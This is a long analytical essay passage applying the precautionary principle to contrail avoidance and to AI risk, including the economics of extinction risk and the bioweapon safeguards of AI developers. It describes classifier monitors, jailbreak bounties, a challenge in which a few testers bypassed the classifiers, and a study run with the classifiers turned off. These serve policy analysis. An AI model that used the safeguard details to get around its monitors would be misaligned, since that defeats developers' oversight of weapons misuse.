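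*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) repairs much of the theorem. Its precaution premise covers only options with exactly one catastrophic outcome each. Its new trade-off premise requires just one case in which it is acceptable to choose the option noticeably more likely to end in catastrophe. The two premises still contradict each other, even if some values cannot be compared. So anyone who thinks a large enough ordinary benefit could ever justify such a choice must reject this form of the principle.

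Steel and Bartha take the other option in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023). They use "lexical" utilities, which rank options by catastrophe first and use ordinary goods only to break ties. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, notes that this satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity, which resembles Peterson's trade-off premise. The principle can therefore be coherent, but following it then means never accepting a higher risk of catastrophe in exchange for ordinary goods.

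Stewart suggests weighing trade-offs first and applying precaution second. The first step is to keep every option that is best under at least one reasonable set of probabilities, and the second is to choose among them using a cautious rule. In the fleet example from the previous section, both kinds of rerouting would pass the first step if some reasonable estimates of the average contrail harm were above 0.03 and others were below it. Doing nothing would not pass unless rerouting could fail.

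None of this is a serious problem for contrails, because neither a contrail nor a tonne of fuel is a catastrophe.

### Does it add anything to cost-benefit analysis?

Other critics think the principle is coherent but unnecessary, because an expected-value calculation already gives great weight to an unlikely disaster if the disaster is bad enough. Supporters reply that regulators often have no reliable probabilities to put into the calculation. They also say that cost-benefit analysis allows precaution without requiring it, and that regulators tend to neglect precaution in practice.

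The critics are mostly right about contrails, because the expected-value rule already favours rerouting the most harmful flights and the precautionary principle adds no further reason to do so. The principle might still stop a government from using uncertainty as an excuse not to calculate the expected value.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to find a core of cases in which precaution is clearly reasonable. In his version, people should follow maximin when they cannot reliably estimate the probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, the options they would reject could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. His everyday example is buying insurance.

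Contrail avoidance fails at least the second condition. In the fleet example, maximin guarantees a gain of 0.011, while another policy might gain 1.79, and a regulator would care about the difference. Contrail avoidance probably fails the third condition too, because about 0.05 K of warming by 2050 is serious but hardly unacceptable in Gardiner's sense. Gardiner's principle therefore doesn't determine what to do. Steel objects that when all four conditions hold, the decision is so easy that most decision rules agree on it.

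### Steel's two tests

Steel's version keeps Manson's three parts and adds two requirements. Consistency means that the principle must not rule out the remedy it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the least costly remedy that meets the consistency requirement. To apply the principle, one sets a safety target, counts missing it as the damage, and then chooses the weakest knowledge condition that still gives a consistent result.

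Steel uses a carbon tax as an example. Climate change could severely harm many millions of people, while an effective tax would cost an estimated 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050. Steel counts the harm from climate change as a catastrophe but not the cost of the tax, so a principle aimed at catastrophes recommends the tax without also forbidding it. Manson objects that Steel gives no common scale for comparing a health catastrophe with an economic one.

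Suppose a regulator decides that neither contrails nor any measure against them should add more than 0.03 K of warming by 2050. *The Climate Opportunities and Risks of Contrail Avoidance* projects 0.054 K of contrail warming without avoidance, which would exceed that limit.

The weakest knowledge condition is that nobody can rule the harm out. This is too weak, because nobody can completely rule out that worldwide rerouting would itself add 0.03 K of warming by sending enough aircraft into humid air. The principle would then both recommend and forbid rerouting.

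The regulator therefore requires support for a claimed harm from at least one credible model or trial. Contrails still meet this condition because at least one credible estimate puts their warming above the target, even though Bickel and colleagues' lower efficacy would cut the projection to about 0.022 K. Rerouting does not meet it, because even 2% more fuel would add at most about 0.0008 K and the trials found fewer contrails. The principle now recommends rerouting and no longer forbids it.

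On the same projections, a programme starting in 2035 would have to remove about 55% of contrail forcing to meet the target. The efficiency test then favours targeted rerouting, which removed 73% of the modelled warming in the American Airlines simulation while using 0.11% more fuel.

A different target can reverse this result. If the limit is 0.2 K, the regulator need not do anything. If no measure may add any warming, every detour breaks the rule because it emits extra CO2. Requiring stronger evidence also weakens the case for rerouting, because scientists are surer about the CO2 than about the contrails. If the regulator demands near-certainty, many contrails no longer count as damage, but the extra CO2 still does. An opponent of rerouting could then cite the precautionary principle in good faith.

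### Which route is the default?

The default is what people do when the evidence does not settle the question. Borella and colleagues apply their 5% cap on the chance of being the worse choice only to the detour, so today's route is the default and flight B keeps to it. Applying the cap to both routes would rule out both, because the detour had a 40.3% chance of being the worse choice and today's route had a chance of about 60%.

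Steel's procedure is to ask for stronger evidence until the remedy passes. Just above 40.3%, only the ordinary route is ruled out, so the aircraft takes the detour. (Used this way, Steel's procedure considers only which route is more likely to be worse. To account for how much worse, the damage condition needs a minimum size.)

Across Borella and colleagues' flights, the default matters less than this example suggests. With today's route as the default and a 5% limit on the risk of net harm, 303 of the 672 proposed detours go ahead. If the default were instead the route with the least predicted harm, and an airline had to be 95% sure that its ordinary route was better before refusing the detour, probably almost all 672 would go ahead. The choice of default therefore affects up to 369 flights, but those account for only 13% of the climate benefit.

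For a whole programme, the default can decide everything, because proof that avoidance works across a busy airspace can only come from trying it.

The Wingspread wording does not settle which default is right. The burden of proof falls on the airline if flying is the activity that needs justifying, but on Google and the other supporters of avoidance if rerouting is the new activity. European practice does not settle the question either. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the Commission's approach, explains that producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must show that their products are safe. For other products and processes, officials decide case by case who has to prove what.

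The burden of proof is better placed on whoever can produce the missing evidence. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri points out that companies have a reason to study an activity if they must show it is safe, but may avoid studying it if others have to prove it harmful. Airlines, for example, could fit humidity sensors to their aircraft, and they would have more reason to do so if they had to justify keeping a route with a large predicted contrail.

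A default can also be temporary. Toxicologists often set a limit for people by dividing a dose that proved acceptable in animals by 100, and they keep that factor until they have better data. An airline could likewise use a default for its contrail forecasts until its data improve.

### Blocked users and delayed releases

An AI safeguard can fail the consistency test by causing the kind of damage it is meant to prevent. Suppose 100 attackers and 100,000 security engineers send similar requests to a model each month, and one attacker in 100 goes on to cause a serious breach. Without a filter, the attackers cause one breach a month. A filter that stops 90 of them prevents 0.9 breaches a month, but it also blocks 1,000 engineers. If one of those engineers leaves open a hole that leads to a breach, the filter causes one breach a month, more than it prevents.

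With a damage condition of half a breach a month, the principle rules out releasing the model either with or without the filter. The developer can fix this by changing the remedy, for example by checking engineers' credentials. If that reduced the number wrongly blocked to 100, the filter would cause only 0.1 breaches a month and the principle would allow it. Most blocked users are only inconvenienced, which falls below the damage condition. Their inconvenience still matters under the efficiency test, where it counts against the filter if a more precise one would be as effective with smaller total losses.

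The filter also has a default, which the developer chooses. When the filter cannot distinguish an engineer from an attacker, it has to either block the request or allow it.

Steel's tests make it harder to justify delaying the release of a model with well-documented benefits. Suppose a hospital trial indicates that a medical model would prevent 200 deaths a month. Researchers suspect, but haven't tested, that at least as many people would die from following the model's confident but wrong advice at home. Suppose also that the damage condition is 100 deaths a month. If a plausible suspicion is enough evidence, the principle rules out both releasing the model and delaying it. If the principle requires evidence from a trial, it rules out only the delay. The developer could instead release the model to hospitals that monitor the results, which would keep much of the benefit while others test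 it for home use.

This reasoning counts a withheld benefit as damage, which again depends on the default used for comparison. The delay harms nobody compared with a world without the model, but 200 more people die each month than if the model were released immediately. The developer can end a delay at any time but cannot bring back the patients who died during it, so being reversible is not enough to justify a delay. Stewart mentions a much larger version of the problem, in which slowing AI research might help prevent human extinction or might delay great improvements in millions of lives.

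### Proportionate to what?

Most official versions of the precautionary principle require a precaution to be proportionate, which seems impossible to judge when nobody knows the size of the harm. The European Commission instead compares the measure with the level of protection that a society has chosen. A measure is disproportionate if a less restrictive one would give the same protection, or if it aims at zero risk. With a limit of 0.03 K of warming, rerouting every flight predicted to form a contrail would be disproportionate if rerouting one flight in twenty were enough to stay within the limit.

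A regulator can use this to decide how to reach a target, but not whether the target is worth its cost. For that, the Commission asks for a comparison of the overall costs of acting and of not acting, which depends on the unknown harm. The break-even harm can still be compared with estimates of the damage. If airlines burned 0.3% more fuel, a worldwide avoidance programme would break even at about $1.2 billion of contrail damage a year. That is well below Johansson and colleagues' lowest estimate, so the cost is proportionate even without agreement on the harm. With 2% more fuel, the break-even figure would be at least $5.4 billion, which is above their lowest estimate but far below their central one, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the cost is proportionate.

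Organizations can also easily count caution twice. Manson worries that under Steel's approach, cautious scientists will report to regulators who then apply a cautious rule. If an AI developer's testers triple their estimate of misuse to be safe, and its managers triple it again, the company will buy safeguards for nine times the harm the testers expect. The testers should report their best estimate and its range, and leave the safety margin to the people who set the target.

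When plausible estimates of the harm fall both above and below the break-even point, a measure can still be proportionate if it is small, temporary and informative. Randall argues that the more evidence a remedy will produce, the less evidence one should need before trying it. Similarly, World Trade Organization rules on food safety and animal and plant health let countries adopt provisional measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but require them to seek better information and review the measures within a reasonable time.

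The Commission would keep such measures for as long as the data remain inadequate and the risk seems too high, which could be forever if nobody does the research. An AI developer that cannot tell whether misuse costs $2 million or $200 million a year could begin by screening only the riskiest tenth of requests and recording how many attackers and engineers the filter stops. It should decide beforehand which results would lead it to extend the filter and which to switch it off.

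## What changes when the possible harm is a catastrophe?

Contrail warming is uncertain, but even the high projections for 2050 are only about a tenth of a degree. Some researchers believe advanced AI could kill everyone. A loss that large can dominate an expected-value calculation even when it is very unlikely, and economists and philosophers disagree about whether the calculation is still useful in such cases.

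### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that, under some standard assumptions, the expected loss from a threat like climate change has no limit. Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

Future consumption per person, as a fraction of today's, can be written as C = e^(−y), so a larger y means a worse outcome. With the common welfare function used earlier and γ = 2, utility is −1/C, or −e^y, so the loss grows exponentially with y. If y follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation, s, the probability of a given y is proportional to e^(−y²/2s²). This shrinks faster than the loss grows, so the expected loss is finite.

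People have to estimate s, the scale parameter, from limited data, and they can't rule out that the true curve is much wider than the data suggest. Averaging over every value of s that fits the data, under a standard assumption about which values were plausible beforehand, gives Student's t-distribution. Its tail shrinks only in proportion to 1/y^(ν+1), where ν rises with the number of observations. Statisticians call such a tail "fat".

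However large ν is, e^y eventually outgrows y^(ν+1), so the sum of loss times probability goes to infinity. With ν = 10 and a scale of 1, going from y = 20 to y = 40 makes the outcome about 1,900 times less likely but 485 million times worse. More data thins the tail, but no finite amount of data makes the sum finite.

Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up almost anything to reduce the threat slightly. But asteroids and engineered pandemics may have fat tails too, and society can't spend everything on each of them.

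In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that the choice of distribution matters, but replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many kinds of uncertainty do not meet. The tail must stay fat no matter how extreme the outcome, and utility must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. Any upper limit on s, however high, makes the expected loss finite.

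The condition on utility is harder to defend. People accept small risks of death for money and convenience every day, so they evidently don't treat death as infinitely bad. An economist can therefore cap the loss from extinction at the value of everyone's remaining life. The expected loss is then finite, but it depends on the cap. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their particular form, and the main idea still holds with a cap, since rare extremes can still account for most of the expected loss, as they can in lopsided estimates of contrail harm.

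### Very small probabilities

A finite loss can still outweigh everything else, particularly if it includes the lives of trillions of people who might live in the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the difficulty in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver. His expected gain is 100 happy days, so by the expected-value rule he should hand over the wallet. If Pascal assigns a lower probability, the mugger can offset it by promising more days.

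In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough prize is better than any modest certainty. Hayden Wilkinson defends it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). Suppose that a slightly smaller chance of success is always acceptable if the prize is much larger, so that a 99.9% chance of saving a million lives is better than a certainty of saving a thousand. Repeating that step about 20,700 times, with a much larger prize each time, reduces the chance to one in a billion, yet each gamble is better than the one before. Anyone who rejects the last gamble has to say either that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C, or that at some point no prize could make up for a 0.1% cut in the chance of winning it.

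Bradley Monton takes the second way out in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), which proposes ignoring probabilities below some threshold. He sets his own threshold at about one in two quadrillion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day.

Ignoring risks below a threshold creates its own problem, because the result depends on how the risks are divided. Suppose an AI developer ignores anything less likely than one in a billion, and each answer its model gives has a one-in-a-trillion chance of starting a catastrophe. At a billion answers a day, the chance of a catastrophe within a year is about 31%, yet the developer would ignore the risk from every answer. It could apply the threshold to a year of operation instead, but then it would have to justify choosing a year rather than a week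 or a century. The same problem arises when a risk is divided into detailed scenarios. If a 1% risk is split into a billion equally likely scenarios, each one falls below the threshold and the whole risk is ignored.

Most published estimates of AI risk are far too high for the problems of tiny probabilities to matter. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records. Even the last figure is 38 times Buffon's threshold, and people buy insurance against less likely harms.

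A single safeguard may remove only a small part of the risk. If each life is valued at $10 million, extinction would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, counting only the 340 million people now living in the United States. A measure that costs $1 billion would then break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by about three in ten million. If the whole risk is 1%, the measure has to remove only 0.003% of it. A 1% risk is substantial, so someone can think the measure worth buying without accepting Pascal's bargain.

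If the whole risk were one in ten billion, removing all of it would be worth only $340,000 to those same people. A billion-dollar measure could then be worth its cost only if we counted vast numbers of people outside that group, most of them in the distant future, and the answer would depend on whether Wilkinson or Monton is right. It is therefore useful to check whether the measure is still worth its cost when we count only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, think much more spending on catastrophic risk would pass this test. They also argue that democratic governments can't use the argument from future generations as a guide, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive.

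### Do the probabilities mean anything?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of AI extinction risk are too unreliable to inform policy. In Knight's terms, extinction caused by AI is an uncertainty rather than a risk, because there are no past cases and no accepted theory from which to calculate its probability. The estimates are therefore opinions expressed as numbers.

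*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a related objection from the sceptic Fearon, who asks how anyone could define something "that, by hypothesis, we cannot currently conceive of". It replies that many leading experts, a good number of them independent of industry, signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This shows that informed people take the danger seriously, but the statement gives no probability and doesn't supply the missing evidence.

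Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has a track record in predicting extinction. That doesn't mean the risk is small, and a government that leaves the risk out of its calculation is treating it as zero. Their argument counts most against policies that are worthwhile if the risk is 5% but wasteful if it is 0.5%, and the attempt to calculate how much to spend shows that some policies are like that.

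### A spending calculation

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so comparable spending might be justified.

In Jones's model, extinction either happens once, after ten years, or not at all. If a country spends a share x of its GDP on prevention each year, the risk is

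δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how effective the spending is. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The baseline also assumes that a life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. The country chooses x to balance lost consumption against a better chance of survival. Jones finds that the best choice is 15.8% of GDP every year.

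That is too much on Jones's own assumptions. Spending at 15.8% for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. It would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 to someone who values their life at $10 million. The equations appear to include ten years of protection but only one year of cost. Including the full cost has the same effect on the best choice as dividing the risk by ten. With that correction, the best choice for a 1% risk is to spend nothing. Spending 15.8% would be right for a 10% risk, and 8.3%, which Jones gives for a 0.5% risk, would be right for a 5% risk.

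A simpler calculation avoids the problem. Suppose each American pays $850, which is 1% of GDP per person, for a single year. By Jones's formula, this removes about 0.69% of the removable risk, so the benefit per person is

$10 million × 1% × 0.5 × 0.69% ≈ $345.

The table varies one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Jones's best share of GDP | Benefit from the first $850 |
|---|---|---|
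| None | 15.8% | $345 |
| Risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% | $173 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | $691 |
| Risk is 5% | not given | $1,727 |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% | $138 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | $553 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part, not 50% | 7.2% | $111 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | $798 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | $173 |
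| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | $518 |
| One future generation counts too, tripling the stakes | 29.5% | $1,036 |

The benefit exceeds $850 only if the risk is 5% or the future generation is counted. With the other inputs at their baseline values, the spending breaks even at a risk of about 2.5%, between the forecasters' 0.38% and the surveyed researchers' 5%. The critics of these probabilities have a point here, because whether the spending is worthwhile depends on whose opinion one takes.

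The result depends mostly on the probability of catastrophe and the effectiveness of the spending. Plausible values of a life differ by a factor of about three, while the estimates of the risk quoted above differ by a factor of 26. Effectiveness is even more uncertain, since nobody has measured how much safety a dollar buys. Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly where the risk was low and the spending ineffective. Correcting the cost would make it zero in more of them.

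The result also depends on the shape of the formula, which makes the first dollar only slightly more effective than the billionth. In most fields, people buy the cheapest precautions first, so early spending achieves more. Suppose the first $10 billion, about $29 per person, removed 1% of the removable risk. That spending would be worth $500 per person even at the baseline risk of 1%. A country could therefore sensibly refuse to spend 1% of its GDP on AI safety and still have good reason to spend $10 billion.

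### How much risk is growth worth?

An earlier paper asks the opposite question. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk of extinction, and v the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, which is about 6 in the United States. Using the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

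δ × v ≤ g.

With δ at 1%, society should continue until v reaches 10. Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, at a speed that depends on γ. If γ is 1, v rises so slowly that society should continue for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when the accumulated risk is 4%. If δ is 2%, it should never start. Jones calls these two values of δ "completely made up", but the choice between them changes the advice from 40 years of AI to none when γ is 1.

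A second version replaces yearly risks with a one-time risk of extinction and calculates the largest risk worth taking. It assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
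| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, utility has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth would justify only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives would justify a much larger risk, because a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both reduce the chance of dying.

Bostrom (2026) takes this further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Considering only people now alive, Bostrom likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. By this reasoning, someone with 40 years left could accept a 97% chance of dying now for a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42.

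Jones points out a difficulty with the models in both papers: they treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. The arithmetic that justifies a 97% chance of extinction would therefore also justify killing 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that, which suggests that adding up expected years of life leaves out something important. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

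### Adopting slowly, testing first

Society can also decide how fast AI spreads. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume a 20% chance that AI will at some point cause a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half the industries using it would then be unable to stop, and would suffer lasting damage of one to five times their output. An industry should adopt AI once the extra output exceeds

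(chance of disaster this year) × (chance of being unable to stop) × (lasting loss).

Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. The 20% probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3% after 40, so the least dangerous industries should adopt first and the others later. Full adoption should take about 40 years if AI raises growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points. A faster-growing technology would do more damage if it went wrong, and in the model that outweighs the cost of a delay. When the damage is smaller than the output AI produces, faster growth calls for faster adoption instead.

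The long delays depend on assuming that society learns about the danger at the same speed however little it uses AI. At the lower growth rate, the adoption rule implies that no industry should use AI for the first 18 years, yet those years without a disaster still count as evidence that AI is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach society more. Gans (2024) studied that case and found that learning from use can justify faster adoption if people can stop using AI. As with contrails, waiting is worth much less when the evidence comes only from trying.

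In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) add disagreement between developers and the public about the expected harm. Suppose a release would earn a developer $50 million, and the public expects it to do $100 million of harm but the developer expects only $20 million. Making the developer pay for whatever harm occurs won't stop the release, because the developer still expects to make $30 million. A tax set in advance could stop it. But to get the right amount of testing as well, the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, and developers would have a reason to misreport that. They show that a regulator does better by limiting the number of users during a test and then approving or withdrawing the product based on the results.

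Liability is even weaker against a catastrophe, because a company can't pay damages greater than its assets, and nobody could collect after an extinction. Testing is also weaker. If a release can't be reversed, the best policy in the model is to allow it only when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. The regulator therefore again needs to know the probability of harm, and can learn it from a test only if the test itself is safe.

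Delay also does more good if developers use the time for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator who promises both a cap on the monthly risk of losing control of AI and a maximum delay of 12 months. The inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its worked example, the group puts the risk at 75% if development runs at full speed for 18 months. A developer could stay within both limits by first putting all its computing power into safety research and then following its normal development path. Computing power doubles every six months, so a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to develop at the normal speed, and can use much of the rest for safety.

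At the lowest safety research productivity for which this plan works, the risk falls to 8% and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. At the productivity Gan considers most consistent with the group's judgements, customers lose 4.1%. If productivity is below 57% of that level, no plan can keep both promises. Nobody has measured this productivity, which also undermines Jones's spending figures.

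Some choices do not depend on the disputed probability. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), compares taking computing power for safety from customers with taking it from research that makes models more capable. Taking it from customers, and using more of it early, cuts the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting estimate. The benefit depends on the starting estimate, but the point at which taking it from research becomes cheaper than taking it from customers is the same for both estimates.

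## What have AI developers paid for before knowing the size of the harm?

In each case below, an AI developer accepted or declined a cost without publishing a figure for the size of the harm. The developers' published reasons suggest which rules they follow in making such decisions.

### Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) because it feared the model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company's self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy required these safeguards for any model that could give significant help with such weapons to someone with only a basic scientific or technical education.

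Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 had passed the capability threshold for AI Safety Level 3 protections when it released the model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. But it takes longer to determine whether a model has passed the threshold when it is close, and Anthropic had not finished evaluating Opus 4 by its release.

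Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the policy required Anthropic to apply the stronger safeguards unless it had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. In terms of the precautionary principle, the safeguards were the default and the developer carried the burden of proof. Anthropic also wanted to practise with the safeguards before it needed them, and said it might remove them if Opus 4 proved less capable than it feared.

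Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that nobody can yet ground an estimate of the risk in solid real-world statistics. Anthropic therefore identified the most likely routes to a weapon and placed significant obstacles along them. It rejected stricter readings of its own policy, such as guarding against every possible route, partly because extreme measures could cost too much for the benefit they bring. That argument requires at least a rough idea of the benefit, so Anthropic must have made some judgement about the size of the harm, but it didn't publish one that outsiders could dispute.

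The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, AI models that scan requests and replies in real time and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic also checks conversations afterwards, vets users who need an exemption, and pays $1,500 to $26,000 to people who report a "universal jailbreak", a way of asking that defeats the safeguards on most questions in a field. The company focuses on universal jailbreaks because it expects an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. More than 100 security controls protect the model itself from theft. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes a file as large as the model hard to steal unnoticed.

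In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version of the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got past them on all eight, and they needed 50 hours on average. Anthropic warns that the version it deployed may be easier to beat, because it uses smaller classifiers and is designed to block fewer harmless requests. Fifty hours of work would deter a casual user, but perhaps not someone already prepared to spend months on a weapon.

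### How the cost fell

The first research version of the classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. That version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic had reduced these refusals by the time it released Opus 4 in May 2025, and described the computing cost then as moderate, so 23.7% may overstate the added computing cost at release.

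The next version adds about 1% to computing and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, or 500 in a million, down from 3,800. The improvement comes from checking in two stages. A detector that uses very little computing reads the model's internal calculations during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a larger classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms because a flagged user gets a second check instead of a refusal. In 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, though Anthropic ran or organised these tests itself.

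If the safeguard works at least as well as before, a 24-fold fall in computing cost lowers the computing part of the break-even harm by the same factor. Contrail avoidance has no comparable saving, because necessary detours still burn fuel even if better software reduces the wasted ones. An AI developer that adopts a safeguard early can find out where the waste is. The 1% figure excludes the salaries of the people who built the system, which Anthropic must pay however few requests it screens.

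### OpenAI's version of the same decision

Two months after Anthropic, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run programs for its user. OpenAI classed it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and calls the decision precautionary.

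The evidence was mixed. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that require searching the literature, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. It did no better than earlier models on a set of virology problems. Seven experts who tried it thought it could greatly speed up the work of people with laboratory experience, but some of its mistakes could have set those people back by months.

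OpenAI's main reason was that its previous models had already been close to the threshold. A company that compares each new model only with the last one may not notice when a series of small increases adds up to something dangerous. This is a good argument for acting before the evidence is clear, though it doesn't establish how early to act.

The agent's safeguards include a monitor that scans biology-related conversations. On a deliberately difficult test set, it caught 83.8% of the dangerous material, but more than a third of what it flagged (35.3%) was not dangerous. OpenAI accepted these false alarms in order to miss less. Such a tradeoff can be expressed as a ratio. Suppose designers set a monitor to block any reply with at least a 10% chance of being dangerous. At exactly 10%, they are indifferent between a 10% chance of a miss and a 90% chance of a needless refusal, so they must consider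 a miss nine times as bad as a needless refusal. Publishing that ratio would give outsiders more information than describing the monitor as "precautionary".

In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. But *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that, as a result, OpenAI's case for releasing a model rested for the first time on its safeguards working, not just on the model being too weak to do much harm.

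### A trial with 153 novices

Neither company could say in 2025 how much a chatbot helps a beginner in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues were already testing this that summer, and published the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use the internet but no AI, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial measured something close to the help the safeguards were meant to block.

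The participants worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
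| Observed | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The observed successes were four out of 77 people and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results favour the AI group slightly. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

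The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial is evidence against mid-2025 models having a very large effect on novices like these, but it doesn't show that the models have no effect, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst case. The participants had a stocked laboratory, which an attacker would have to build, but they had only eight weeks and limited practice at getting good answers from AI. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work.

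The trial also estimates only how much AI changes the risk, and a developer needs other numbers too, including the starting chance of a disaster, which nobody has measured. Suppose an unaided novice has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. If AI multiplies that chance by 1.4, it adds $4 million a year. At the top of the range it adds about $16 million, and at the bottom it reduces the loss by $2.6 million because bad advice hinders novices. With a different starting chance, the same factor of 1.4 could justify an expensive safeguard or hardly any.

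### From "cannot rule out" to "can"

Newer models have made part of the 2025 doubt out of date. In its system card for the 2026 model Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the higher threshold of helping to create new ones, but called this much less clear than for earlier models. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states directly that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. In its *GPT-5.6 August update*, OpenAI likewise treats its August 2026 models as High capability in biology. The companies based these judgements on their own tests and not on actual attacks, but the judgements suggest that the safeguards of 2025 were only months early.

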